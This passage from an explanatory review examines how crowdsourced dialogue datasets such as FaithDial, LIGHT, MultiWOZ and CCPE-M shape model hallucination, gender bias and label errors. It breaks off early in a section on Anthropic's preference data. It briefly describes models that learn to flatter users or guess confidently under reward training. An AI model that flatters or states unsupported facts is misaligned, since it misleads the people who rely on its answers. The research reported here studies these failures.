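Several of the same researchers then tried correcting the data. For *FaithDial* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022), ten trained Mechanical Turk workers edited 5,649 of the conversations, replacing unsupported material with information from the chosen sentence. They had to paraphrase the sentence, add content to generic replies and admit when the sentence didn't answer a question. They also wrote as a bot that doesn't claim to have a human life.

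In one conversation, the apprentice is afraid of sharks and asks whether the wizard surfs. In the original, the wizard replies "I absolutely love to surf" and later mentions "a little hidden cove near me". In the edited version, the wizard says it can't surf because it is a bot, then describes what surfers do. When the apprentice asks about waves away from the ocean, the wizard says that some lakes and rivers have them.

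The workers changed 84.7% of the wizards' replies. They also changed 28.1% of the apprentices' messages, often because the next question no longer made sense. In a check of 500 edited replies, the source supported 94.4%, compared with 20.9% of the replies in the original conversations.

Dziri and colleagues trained T5, a language model from Google, on the original conversations and, separately, on the edited ones. Human raters found unsupported statements in 55.8% of the replies after training on the originals and 23.2% after training on the edited versions. Both models had been pretrained on the same internet text, so the wizards' replies must have caused a large part of the problem. The edited collection was also much smaller, so the improvement is unlikely to have come from having more examples.

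These results show that models don't always amplify unsupported statements. After training on the original conversations, T5 made unsupported statements less often than the wizards, whose rate was 71.4% in this study. After training on the edited conversations, it made them about four times as often as the editors, whose rate was 5.6%. A preference for the most common kind of reply can't explain the second result, because nearly all the replies in the edited data were supported. Patterns learned in earlier training may be responsible, or T5 may have misinterpreted some of the source sentences.

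A further training step reduced the rate slightly, to 19.9%. It added the loss

L = −log [ exp(c · x⁺) / Σ exp(c · x′) ]

where c is a list of numbers representing the conversation and its source, and x⁺ represents a supported reply. The sum covers that reply and up to eight unsupported ones. The loss falls as c becomes more similar to the supported reply than to the others. This model handled 83.2% of unanswerable questions properly, compared with 33.3% for a T5 model trained on the original data. The second model had used a different training method, so the data may not account for the whole difference.

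Raters also found replies from the models trained on edited data more engaging. But they scored engagement only for replies that the source supported, so the comparison leaves out unsupported ones, such as stories about surfing and hidden coves, which some people might have found more engaging.

The benefit extended to other collections but was smaller. On TopicalChat, T5 made unsupported statements in 41.0% of replies after training on *FaithDial*, compared with 71.4% after training on TopicalChat itself. Raters found the *FaithDial*-trained model's replies there less cooperative and less engaging. An automatic checker trained on the edited data undercounted unsupported replies, flagging only 4.3% of those from the T5 model for which people had found 23.2% unsupported.

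### Teaching a model to state what it doesn't know

Wizards who added facts from memory at least knew them, but a model that imitates these wizards may state facts it hasn't learned. Later researchers studied this problem by comparing the training examples with what the model had already learned, instead of with a source text.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, trained a Google model to answer factual questions. They called a fact unknown if the model never gave the right answer in repeated attempts before training. The model learned unknown facts slowly, and its answers to other questions got worse as it did. A simple formula fitted its accuracy on those questions well:

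accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts the model has learned, and U is the share made up of unknown facts it has learned. If half of the facts are unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should score about 40.6%, and one that has learned everything about 36.4%. Stopping training early or removing the unknown facts therefore avoids most of the harm.

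Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found that learning new facts can interfere with similar facts a model already knows. Training on unknown facts lowered a model's accuracy on facts it had known by about 15 percentage points. Penalising the model for drifting from its earlier predictions reduced the drop to about 2 points. They then taught the model up to a million invented facts about which country a place is in. Invented names that resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", lowered its accuracy on real places by up to 39 points, while random codes used as names lowered it by 4 at most. If the model had merely learned to answer whether or not it knew, the codes should have done as much damage.

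Copying still seems to matter for questions that the model could never answer. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) found that a model's replies to unfamiliar questions resemble the replies it saw to unfamiliar questions in training. When those training replies were changed to "I don't know", the model gave that answer more often as questions became less familiar. Placing the same number of "I don't know" replies at random didn't have this effect. *FaithDial*'s editors had similarly admitted ignorance where the source gave no answer.

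Reward training can also teach a model to make unsupported statements, even if it has none to copy. Kang and colleagues gave a model 2 points for a right answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. When "I don't know" also lost 3 points, the model guessed at unfamiliar questions, since a guess had some chance of being right. When "I don't know" lost nothing, the model increasingly declined to answer. Under this second reward, a guess is worthwhile only if its chance p of being right is above 60%, because 2p − 3(1 − p) is positive only when p is above 0.6.

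The mix of new facts matters as well as their number. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, trained models on the birth years, degrees and universities of invented people. The models hallucinated most when one kind of fact, such as every degree subject, was entirely new to them, even if the training included few such facts. Adding some known facts near the end of training repaired much of the damage. The wizards' personal remarks might be similar, because a model can't know anything about an anonymous worker's life, but the experiment didn't include conversations.

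Training on general requests can also make a model less faithful to text it has been given, and working from given text is closer to the wizard's task. In *Dancing in Chains*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) first trained a model to answer from supplied passages, then on open-ended requests without passages. Its faithfulness score on summaries and full-sentence answers fell from 0.82 to 0.55, and longer replies explained only part of the drop. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) suggests that models learn to give supplied text less weight because few requests in three common training sets depend on it. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (2025) proposes putting the relevant source text before the response during training, so that the model learns to use it.

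In *Stick to What You Know* (August 2026), Becker, Kemmler and colleagues tried a repair like *FaithDial*'s on OASST1, a crowdsourced collection of conversations with an assistant. Before training the model on the answers, they asked it several questions about each claim and removed the claims it couldn't recall consistently. In the trained model's short biographies, the share of claims that Wikipedia supported rose from 36.0% to 56.2%. But the model refused to write about 252 of the 500 people, up from 4, and the number of supported claims fell by about half.

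Becker and colleagues also varied the share of known claims while keeping the number of answers and refusals in the training data the same. When the model was trained only on known claims, 51.8% of the claims in its biographies were supported. With half known and half unknown claims, 39.5% were supported, almost the same as the 39.1% with only unknown claims. The model trained only on known claims also refused far more often, so part of its advantage may come from avoiding obscure people. If the result holds for other data, removing only some of the unknown claims may do little to reduce unsupported claims in the model's output.

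## LIGHT: gender bias in characters and dialogue written by workers

Workers made up nearly everything in LIGHT, a text-based fantasy game that Facebook's AI laboratory built for research, including the places, the characters and the dialogue. In *Queens are Powerful too* (2019), Dinan, Fan and colleagues found that the workers wrote about more men than women, and that the output of a model trained on their dialogues was skewed even further towards men. The model was trained only to imitate text, with no reward for favouring men. But it had first been trained on a huge amount of Reddit text, so the workers may not be the only source of the bias.

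### A world written by workers

*Learning to Speak and Act in a Fantasy Text Adventure Game* (Urbanek, Fan and colleagues, 2019) describes how Mechanical Turk workers created the LIGHT world through a series of tasks. Given a category such as "graveyard", a worker described a place, invented its history and named the places next to it. In further tasks, workers listed the characters and objects found there and wrote a PersonaChat-style persona of three to five sentences for each character. They produced 663 locations, 3,462 objects and 1,755 characters, including gravediggers and orcs.

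The software then put two characters in one of these places and had two workers play them. At each turn a worker wrote a message and could also act ("give scepter to servant") or show a feeling, for example by blushing. In one of the 10,777 dialogues, a servant polishing the king's sceptre is startled by a bearskin rug and drops the crown.

New workers had to pass a test, workers rated their partners, and the researchers read at least two dialogues from each worker. They looked for profanity, modern objects and workers who ignored their character, but don't mention checking the balance of men and women. They chose a fantasy setting because they expected workers to share an idea of what such a world contains, and they wanted the data to reflect that idea. Many people probably imagine more kings and knights than queens in such a world.

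### Farmer Bob and farmer Bob's wife

Dinan and colleagues used a list of gendered words, such as "king" and "she", to compare six collections of dialogue. In LIGHT, 73.4% of the gendered words were male, the highest share of the six. The figure was 69.8% for Reddit, 65.9% for Wizard of Wikipedia, 53.5% for Empathetic Dialogues and 50.1% for ConvAI2, the contest version of PersonaChat.

Annotators also labelled the characters by gender and found 258 male and 159 female ones, a ratio of 1.6 to 1. Another 1,460 had no stated gender, so the ratio describes only about a fifth of the characters, and the annotators may have guessed the gender of some of those. The personas mentioned men 1,238 times and women 439 times.

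Many of the female characters are described mainly in relation to a man. Farmer Bob's persona includes the line "I love being close to the earth." His wife has no name, and her persona includes "I help Farmer Bob everyday on the farm." Three annotators checked all the personas for offensive content and flagged just over 2% of them, which the researchers removed. The annotators flagged neither farmer Bob's wife nor a wife whose husband "only seems to stay with me out of duty". A filter for offensive text therefore leaves most personas of this kind in the dataset.

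The personas also shaped the dialogues. In one, a wife whose persona is about cooking and cleaning meets a merchant and talks mostly about dust. When the merchant suggests that they both do their jobs, she replies, "Don't take that tone with me!"

Workers from the same marketplace created slightly more female characters than male ones for ConvAI2, 1,109 to 1,048. The fantasy setting therefore probably accounts for much of the imbalance in LIGHT, as Dinan and colleagues suspect.

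### Measuring amplification with four bins

To test a model, the researchers gave it a conversation from the test set and let it write the next message. They sorted these tests into four bins by whether the worker's actual reply contained no gendered words, only male ones, only female ones or both. In each bin they measured how many of the model's gendered words were male.

The paper's appendix gives the same figures for a model trained only on Reddit and for one trained on Reddit and then ConvAI2.

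| Gendered words in the worker's reply | Share of test replies | Male share, Reddit only | Male share, Reddit then LIGHT | Male share, Reddit then ConvAI2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 74% | 88% | 71% |
| Only male | 27% | 82% | 90% | 78% |
| Only female | 8% | 53% | 78% | 52% |
| Both | 5% | 63% | 80% | 67% |

When the worker had used only female words, 78% of the LIGHT model's gendered words were male. In one such test, after a character introduced herself as Abigail, the model wrote, "my name is abigail. i am the king of this kingdom."

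Even a model that imitated the workers perfectly would use some male words in that bin, because it couldn't know that the worker would mention a queen and not a king. But 78% is higher than the male share in the workers' dialogues as a whole, even though this bin contains only the cases in which workers mentioned women and not men.

The bins can also be combined into one figure. If replies are about equally long in every bin, the overall male share is

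M = Σ sᵢgᵢmᵢ / Σ sᵢgᵢ

where sᵢ is the bin's share of the replies, gᵢ the percentage of words that are gendered and mᵢ the male share of those words. This gives about 74% for the workers and 88% for the model. The model therefore amplified the imbalance as well as inheriting it.

### Reddit or the workers

The model was trained on about 2.2 billion Reddit examples before LIGHT, roughly 20,000 for every message in LIGHT's training set. About 70% of the gendered words in the Reddit data were male, so the model's bias may have come from Reddit.

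The appendix results suggest that little of the amplification came from Reddit. In the female-only bin, the male share was 53% after training on Reddit alone and 78% after further training on LIGHT. Further training on ConvAI2 instead left it at 52%, so further training doesn't raise the share by itself. All three models presumably chose their replies by the same kind of search as Blender, so the search can't explain why the share rose only in the LIGHT model.

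Training on Reddit may still explain why the model used more male than female words before it was trained on LIGHT. By the same formula, about 74% of the Reddit-only model's gendered words were male on LIGHT's test conversations, the same share as in the workers' dialogues. The figure for the ConvAI2 model was 71%, although its extra training data was balanced. Part of this must come from the test conversations, since a model will mention kings if its partner does. The researchers report no model trained on LIGHT alone, so the workers' dialogues may have had such a large effect partly because they reinforced a bias the model already had.

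### Three remedies

Dinan and colleagues tried three ways to reduce the bias:

1. **Swapping words.** A program copied every dialogue that contained gendered words and replaced each with its counterpart, such as "grandmother" with "grandfather". This is cheap but can produce bad grammar, since "her" may correspond to either "his" or "him".
2. **Collecting new data.** Workers rewrote gendered personas for the opposite gender and invented new characters. Other tasks used these personas for 507 new dialogues, in which the researchers asked workers to assume that men and women were equals. The new dialogues added about 6% to the collection.
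3. **Adding control tokens.** During training, a marker at the end of the input showed which of the four bins the reply belonged to. As with CTRL's labels, a person could later choose a bin to steer the model's replies.

Workers inventing new characters got explicit instructions to write "strong and diverse descriptions" and avoid stereotypes. The example they saw was a woman who explores unknown lands. They still created three times as many men as women, a more lopsided ratio than in the original data. Dinan and colleagues take this as evidence of bias in the pool of workers. It doesn't follow that the workers were mostly men, since women were a slight majority of the Americans whom Difallah and colleagues surveyed on Mechanical Turk. The quoted instructions also never ask for more women. In the end the researchers discarded the new male characters to balance the collection. (Their table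 nevertheless lists 120 men among the new characters.)

The table shows what each remedy did to the model's use of gendered words.

| | Gendered words where the worker used none | Gendered words where the worker used only female ones | Male share in the female-only bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| No remedy | 2.4% | 2.4% | 78% |
| Swapped words | 0.9% | 1.2% | 56% |
| New data | 2.8% | 4.6% | 72% |
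| Control tokens | 0.1% | 4.8% | 3% |
| All three | 0.1% | 5.8% | 7% |

Swapping words lowered the male share, but the model also used fewer gendered words of either kind. The new dialogues alone made little difference, perhaps because there were so few of them.

The control tokens' apparently near-perfect results come from a test in which the model received the bin of the worker's real reply, which indicated whether to mention women. In an actual conversation that information isn't available, so the developer has to choose a setting. When the researchers set the combined model to use both male and female words every time, about half of its gendered words were male, but gendered words made up around 9% of everything it wrote, compared with 6.7% even in the workers' replies that mentioned both men and women.

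The researchers concluded that the combination worked best. Its replies shared slightly more words with the workers' replies than the untreated model's did, with overlap scores of 12.0 and 11.4. A classifier marked 10.4% of its replies as offensive, compared with 14.3% for the untreated model and 13.0% for the workers. But the tokens alone did slightly better in the female-only bin, so they probably account for most of the improvement in gender balance.

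For the test with people, the researchers set the combined model to avoid all gendered words, so it treated men and women equally by rarely mentioning either. Judges found it harder to guess the speaker's gender and found the conversations just as engaging.

None of these counts measures how a model portrays women. One of LIGHT's queens says, "I spend my days doing embroidery and having a talk with the ladies." Her line would improve the balance of gendered words. The word lists also leave out "wench" and "hag", which are common in LIGHT.

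### Large models now write more women, in some stories

Nobody appears to have repeated the LIGHT experiment by training a large current model on a small set of human dialogues and measuring its gender bias. Other studies show that later training can still change such a model's choices, though the change can't always be predicted from the training data.

In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models for stories about people in 106 occupations. Women were the main character in at least 80% of the stories for 35 occupations, and men were for only five. GPT-2 XL, from 2019, gave 82% of its stories a male lead. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning and human feedback caused the reversal, but GPT-2 XL also differs from newer models in many other ways.

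OLMo 3 allows a better comparison because its developers published the model and its training data at each stage. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) asked each version for stories about workers without stating the workers' gender. Imitation training on example answers multiplied the odds of a female character by 2.3. By the end of reward training, the odds were 3.1 times those of the original model, which would raise a 50% chance to 76%. The margins of error of the two estimates overlap, so the later stages may have added little.

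Word counts can't explain this shift. The 2.1 million examples used for imitation training contain only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and they mostly associate the 15 occupations in the study with men. The training also left the stereotypes in place, with carpenters and mechanics still the least likely to be women. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found similar persistence in Mistral and Falcon models, whose gender bias before instruction training correlated with their bias afterward at 0.98 or higher.

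Reward training could push a model towards favouring men or women. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested 16 reward models, which score a model's replies during this training. On one test of gender and occupation, six favoured men, four favoured women and six showed no clear preference.

The move towards women doesn't extend to every kind of story. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, had six models continue 23,800 stories about talking animals. The animal was male in 40.6% of them and female in 2.2%, while the rest used "it" or avoided pronouns. When people completed nearly the same story, 39.9% made the animal male and 13.4% female. The six models included GPT-4o, which wrote mostly about women in the study on occupations, but none of them made more than 3.8% of the animals female. Developers may have corrected the cases that critics test most often.

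### What a small data set can still change

Research on other biases suggests that later training changes surface habits more easily than deep ones. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, asked OLMo 3 to make 4,442 arbitrary choices, then put each question into 30 everyday situations. The model always picked the monarch when asked for a random butterfly, and it still did so in 93% of the situations. When asked for a random number, it picked 42 in 73% of its answers, but in only 13% once the question was put into the situations. Imitation training raised the share of questions with a fragile preference, like the one for 42, from 8% to 25%, but raised the share with a persistent preference only from 9.8% to 10.8%. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, swapped the instruction data of two models and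 tested for 32 reasoning errors. The pattern of errors depended more on the original model than on the instruction data.

A small training set can still change a narrow behaviour. *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* (2025) reports success in training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 750 sentences that a program generated from templates. Each sentence is about someone's job and combines words for assertiveness and warmth. In *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025), fine-tuning left no detectable gender bias in how a Mistral model labelled emotions. Changing the prompt had not achieved this. People wrote the Polish examples in *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning* (2025), but these taught proofreading and translation, not conversation. According to the paper, too few examples can damage a model.

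The word swapping that helped with LIGHT has had mixed results in newer models. In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) removed stereotypes from a collection of text, balanced the groups it mentioned by swapping words, and trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on the result. The models' scores on bias tests didn't consistently improve. The researchers also point out that training on any new text can change these scores, so a fair test needs a second model trained on the unaltered version. Dinan and colleagues had such a model for LIGHT, so their drop from 78% to 56% can be attributed to the swapped words.

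## MultiWOZ, Taskmaster-1 and CCPE-M: how instructions and settings shape task dialogues

LIGHT's workers could invent almost anything. Workers who booked hotels or discussed films for a study had less freedom, because the researchers decided what they would ask for and sometimes supplied the words. A habit a model learns from such conversations may come from the instructions rather than the workers.

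### Who played the assistant

*MultiWOZ* (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018) describes 10,438 written conversations between a tourist and a clerk at an information centre in Cambridge. Mechanical Turk workers, 1,249 in all, played both roles. Software generated each tourist's task at random. One tourist needs a four-star hotel in the centre with free wifi, for three people and five nights, and then an Australasian restaurant nearby, or a British one if there is none. As in the restaurant conversations that Wen and colleagues collected, the clerk filled in a form whose entries became training labels. The form also searched a database. The test set contains only conversations in which the tourist completed the whole task, so scores on it don't show how a model performs when a conversation goes wrong.

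In the 5,507 spoken conversations of Taskmaster-1, Mechanical Turk workers played the user and trained analysts played the assistant. A single worker wrote both sides of each remaining conversation. Byrne and colleagues sometimes told users to change their minds, or told analysts to say that an item was unavailable, so that the data would include such cases.

CCPE-M is a set of 502 spoken conversations about films. For *Coached Conversational Preference Elicitation*, Radlinski, Balog and colleagues (2019) paid crowdworkers on a site they don't name to play the user. The people playing the assistant had written guidelines and got feedback on practice conversations. Hansen and Søgaard, who later studied the collection, call them trained assistants, while the description of *coached conv pref* on Hugging Face calls them paid crowdworkers. Both may be right, since Radlinski and colleagues don't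 explain where they found the assistants.

Radlinski and colleagues wanted to learn how people describe their tastes in their own words, so they told the assistants not to bring up particular directors, actors or genres.

### How "like" spread from the guidelines

The word "like" spread from the guidelines into the conversations anyway. Hansen and Søgaard (2021), in *Guideline Bias in Wizard-of-Oz Dialogues*, found that forms of "like" make up 20 of the guidelines' 324 words and appear in more than half of the sentences. The assistants used the word in 72% of their opening messages, and when they did, 58% of users repeated it in their first reply.

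People discussing films would often say "like" without prompting, and the paper does not report how often users said it when the assistant avoided the word. To test the influence of the question's wording, Hansen and Søgaard asked Mechanical Turk workers to imagine a question about films that contained "like", "love" or "prefer", and collected 40 answers for each verb. Workers were more likely to use a verb when it had appeared in the question. The question alone may have a smaller effect than these results suggest, because the sample task also told workers that they "like" a particular film, such as Harry Potter.

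The published examples show how a guideline could lead to a model's error:

1. The guidelines told assistants to ask "what kind of movies they like and why they generally like that kind".
2. An assistant asked a worker, "What kind of movies do you like".
3. The worker answered, "I like science fiction movies."
4. The researchers labelled this as a preference about a genre. From many such sentences, a model can learn to treat "like" as the sign of a preference.
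5. Hansen and Søgaard changed "I like Terminator 2" to "I am out of this world passionate about Terminator 2". The preference is now stronger, but a model that relies on "like" may miss it.

The fifth step is an illustration, because the paper reports only overall scores, not individual mistakes. The model had to decide whether a user's sentence expressed a preference and, if so, whether it was about a film, a genre, a person or something else. BERT, a language model from Google, got an F1 score of 79.1 out of 100 on the original test. When the researchers replaced 219 uses of "like" with the "passionate" phrase, the score fell to 73.8. The change affected at most 219 of the 1,033 test sentences. If F1 behaves roughly like accuracy here, the model did about 25 percentage points worse on those sentences.

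Replacing "like" with "love" hardly changed the score, which was 78.8. The phrases that lowered the score were long and odd, and some made the sentence ungrammatical, so their strangeness may explain part of the drop. But the researchers also trained BERT on data in which they had replaced about 400 uses of "like" with phrases such as "get a kick out of". This model scored 78.2 on the "passionate" test, although it had never seen that phrase in training. Relying on "like" therefore probably caused much of the original drop.

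The limited variety of the training data explains much less of the model's errors on other people's writing. On 211 sentences from film discussions on Reddit, BERT scored 65.9, a drop of 13.2 points. More varied training data raised this by only 1.6 points, equivalent to three or four sentences. The Reddit sentences were written rather than spoken, and 56% of them expressed a preference about a film, compared with 30% in the original test.

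The guidelines probably also influenced what the workers talked about. Radlinski and colleagues report that users named a genre in 95% of conversations but a person, such as an actor or director, in only 33%. Asking what "kind" of film someone likes invites a genre, and the assistants weren't allowed to bring up actors, so these percentages are weak evidence of how much people care about who is in a film.

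### The order of questions in Taskmaster-1

Byrne and colleagues used two versions of the assistant's guidelines for booking cinema tickets. One listed the film, then the city, then the cinema, and the other reversed the order. Hansen and Søgaard compared about 900 conversations that mentioned all three.

| What came first in the conversation | Film listed first | Cinema listed first |
|---|---|---|
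| Film before city | 75% | 57% |
| City before cinema | 90% | 92% |
| Film before cinema | 88% | 86% |

Hansen and Søgaard conclude that the guidelines clearly influenced the conversations, but only the order of film and city changed much. The cinema usually came last, even when the guidelines listed it first. People normally need to choose a city before they can choose a cinema. The users' instructions may also have affected the order, since the published version tells them to choose a film first and then a city.

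Hansen and Søgaard didn't train a model on these conversations. A model trained only on the first version might predict too often that the film comes before the city, and using two versions reduces that risk.

### Errors in MultiWOZ's labels

A booking program has to keep a record of what the user wants, such as a cheap hotel in the north with parking. Researchers score this record by joint goal accuracy, the share of turns in which every entry matches its label, so a single wrong label can make a correct record count as a failure.

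MultiWOZ has many wrong labels because the clerks had to fill in the form while carrying on the conversation. Eric, Goel and colleagues (2019), in *MultiWOZ 2.1*, found entries that were misspelt, missing or a turn late, and one clerk had entered "Thursday" as a departure time. They paid other workers to check the conversations and changed labels in 40% of turns.

Five models' scores then fell by 2 to 4 points. One reason was that the corrections changed 6,279 blank entries to "don't care", meaning the user has no preference, and models often left these entries blank.

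Three more corrected versions followed. *MultiWOZ 2.2* (2020) reports that models scored about the same as on version 2.1. In *MultiWOZ 2.3*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2020) mainly corrected the labels for what each message does, such as making a request or an offer, and also marked phrases that refer to something earlier in the conversation. For *MultiWOZ 2.4*, Ye, Manotumruksa and Yilmaz (2021) went back to version 2.1 and spent a month correcting its validation and test sets themselves instead of hiring workers. The table gives their scores for the models TRADE and SUMBT on each version.

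| Version | Main change to the labels | TRADE | SUMBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | None (original) | 48.6% | 48.8% |
| 2.1 | Changed in 40% of turns | 45.6% | 49.0% |
| 2.2 | Changed in about 30% of conversations | 46.6% | 49.7% |
| 2.3 | Message types and references back | 49.2% | 52.9% |
| 2.4 | Changed in 41% of validation and test turns | 55.1% | 61.9% |

Eight models scored 5 to 17 points higher on MultiWOZ 2.4 than on 2.1, although Ye and colleagues did not change the training labels. The models had evidently been more accurate than their scores on the old test indicated. Five computer science students checked 50 of the conversations and preferred the new labels in about 20% of cases and the old ones in about 1%.

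The corrections also changed how some models ranked. SAVN beat SOM-DST by 54.9% to 51.2% on version 2.1, but SOM-DST led by 66.8% to 60.6% on the cleaner version 2.4. STAR, an earlier model by Ye and colleagues, gained the most and was already the best of the eight models on version 2.1.

Some of the errors came from unclear instructions, not carelessness. *Annotation Inconsistency and Entity Bias in MultiWOZ* (Qian, Beirami and colleagues, 2021) prints two conversations in which the tourist wants to see architecture in the centre, the clerk suggests All Saints Church, and the tourist asks for more details. The first clerk recorded the church's name as something the tourist wanted, and the second didn't. The model SimpleTOD recorded the name in the second conversation, which counted as a mistake because the clerk hadn't.

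Qian and colleagues added missing entries of this kind, changing more than 70% of the conversations. Scores for three models rose by 9 to 11 points over version 2.2. Ye and colleagues often did the opposite, deleting details that only the clerk had mentioned, such as the area a museum was in, but keeping the names of places that tourists asked about. Both approaches raised scores, so applying one rule consistently may matter more than which rule is chosen.

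### A few names appear again and again

Cambridge is the destination in about half of the train bookings in MultiWOZ, although there are 13 possible destinations. Qian and colleagues measured how evenly the values for each kind of entry are spread, using

H = Σ rᵢ log_R(1/rᵢ)

where R is the number of possible values and rᵢ is the share of entries with value i. The result is 1 if all the values are equally common and 0 if only one ever occurs. It is 0.75 for train destinations and only 0.22 for whether a hotel should have parking, but almost exactly 1 for the day of a booking.

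Workers' habits probably explain little of this. Software generated the tourists' tasks, which were set around a visit to Cambridge, so many of the trains would naturally go there. In Taskmaster-1's self-dialogues, workers could choose any film and almost any city. They mentioned 8,218 different names, compared with 1,338 in all of MultiWOZ.

Models learned these names and used them where they didn't belong. In one conversation, a tourist asked for a train on Wednesday. SimpleTOD recorded the day correctly but also entered Cambridge as the destination, although nobody had mentioned Cambridge.

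The original test set can hide this tendency because the same names are common there too. Qian and colleagues therefore made a new test set by replacing the names with ones that weren't in the training data. Joint goal accuracy for a BART-based model fell from 56% to 27%. In one altered conversation, the clerk offered the Hotel Kings Cross and the tourist accepted, but the model recorded "a and b guest house", which appears nowhere in the conversation.

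A fall this large can come from a smaller drop in accuracy on individual entries, because a record counts as correct only if every entry is right. Suppose a record has five entries and the model gets each right independently 89% of the time. All five will be right in 56% of records (0.89⁵). If accuracy on each entry falls to 77%, all five will be right in 27%. A wrong hotel name can also stay in the record for the rest of the conversation and count as an error at every turn. Some of the replacement names came from American places, such as "best western of long beach", so the altered conversations may also have been harder to follow. But confusing text alone can't explain why the model produced particular names that didn't appear in those conversations.

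### The same task in a laboratory and on Mechanical Turk

In *The Lab vs The Crowd*, Lopes, Chiyah Garcia and Hastie (2020) used two settings to collect conversations about the same emergency. An operator and an assistant had to send robots to find and put out a fire on an offshore energy platform before time ran out. In both settings, the person playing the assistant chose nearly all messages from a menu.

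In the laboratory, one of the researchers played the assistant. People from the university campus played the operator and spoke aloud to a social robot or a smart speaker while watching a simulation. This produced 63 usable conversations. On Mechanical Turk, pairs of workers played the two roles in a text chat, for $1.40 to $1.60 each. Removing pairs who weren't doing the task left 147 conversations.

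The laboratory conversations were longer, averaging 49 messages compared with 25. Some workers playing the operator broke the safety procedure. One ordered a robot to put out the fire before any robot had inspected the area, which never happened in the laboratory.

Lopes and colleagues trained a small neural network to choose the assistant's next move and used hand-written rules to exclude moves the procedure didn't allow. They tested each version on conversations from the same setting as its training data.

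| Training conversations | Approximate number of messages | Correct next moves |
|---|---|---|
| 63 from the laboratory | 3,100 | 66.2% |
| 63 from Mechanical Turk | 1,500 | 58.1% |
| 147 from Mechanical Turk | 3,600 | 65.0% |

The researchers conclude that a model needs fewer than half as many laboratory conversations as Mechanical Turk conversations to reach similar accuracy. But the advantage almost disappears when the data is measured in messages, because the 63 laboratory conversations contain nearly as many messages as the 147 from Mechanical Turk. The laboratory test was also easier in one respect, because one experienced person had made all the choices the model had to predict.

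Models trained on the Mechanical Turk conversations also tended to give fewer updates on the robots and fewer messages such as "Hold on 2 seconds", which can reassure an operator under stress. Lopes and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the workers' habit of getting through tasks quickly, or that people need more such messages when talking face to face than in a text chat.

A more serious problem was that the model trained on all the Mechanical Turk conversations chose the right move only 31.7% of the time when Lopes and colleagues tested it in the laboratory setting. They don't report the reverse test, so it's unclear whether a model trained in the laboratory would do any better with the workers. The two settings also differed in several ways, including whether people spoke or typed and whether the assistant was one expert or many novices. Lopes and colleagues planned to repeat the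 Mechanical Turk collection with a single assistant to separate these effects.

Whether the laboratory data was worth its cost depends on where the system will be used. The paper doesn't give the laboratory's costs, but the workers' pay for the 147 Mechanical Turk conversations would have been about $440, before Amazon's commission and the discarded conversations. At that price, the 2.3 Mechanical Turk conversations that matched one laboratory conversation cost about $7, which would hardly cover a researcher's time for a session. The laboratory was therefore probably poor value for accuracy within each setting. It was probably worth paying for if the system is an emergency assistant that trained staff will talk to, because the cheaper data prepared the model badly for spoken conversations with people who followed the procedure.

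### Scores on these benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

No one appears to have published a full audit of these three collections in 2025 or 2026, although researchers still use MultiWOZ widely. *Dynamic Knowledge Fusion for Multi-Domain Dialogue State Tracking* (2026) calls the dataset a "rigorous testbed" and lists the corrections in versions 2.1 to 2.4.

*clem:todd* (2025), the closest thing to an audit, presents a common framework for comparing booking systems built on large language models. It leaves out two systems with published MultiWOZ results, one because it repeatedly produced errors and the other, ProTOD, because its public code lacked essential parts. These problems make the published scores hard to check, but they don't show that the scores were wrong.

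Recent MultiWOZ success rates are also hard to compare because papers use different versions of the dataset, with different labels, and define success differently. *Empowering LLMs in Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2025) uses MultiWOZ 2.2 and counts a conversation as successful if the system provides all the details the user needs, such as a phone number. *SpeakRL* (2025) uses MultiWOZ 2.4 and has a language model judge whether the final reply meets every requirement, including the booking.

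Newer benchmarks can have similar faults. *ReIn* (2026) tests a method for helping assistants recover from misunderstandings. It builds its test from τ-bench, a popular benchmark for assistants that use software tools, but had to filter out τ-bench's noisy annotations first.

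## Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues: workers' preferences and flattery

In the collections described so far, people wrote the replies that a model learned to produce. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), the AI company Anthropic instead had workers talk to a language model and choose between two possible replies at each turn. The model then learned to write the kind of reply that workers chose. This can teach a model to flatter even if no worker wrote anything flattering, because people tend to like being agreed with.

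### Two replies at every turn

For the helpfulness data, workers asked for advice, information or help with writing, and chose the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model into saying something offensive or helping with something harmful, such as a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful reply. Training then treated the other reply as the better one. A typical conversation had about four choices, and the researchers left out those in which the worker expressed only the weakest preference. That left about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

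Bai and colleagues mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, but told them that "lying isn't helpful". The detailed instructions give several possible replies to someone introducing a new dog to their cat. In one, the assistant mentions its family's three cats and two dogs and passes on advice from its son Cody. The instructions call this misleading because an assistant shouldn't claim to have a life of its own. Models trained on PersonaChat had learned to make such claims.

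The researchers didn't expect workers to check many facts, and workers often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work.

### A few dozen people's judgement

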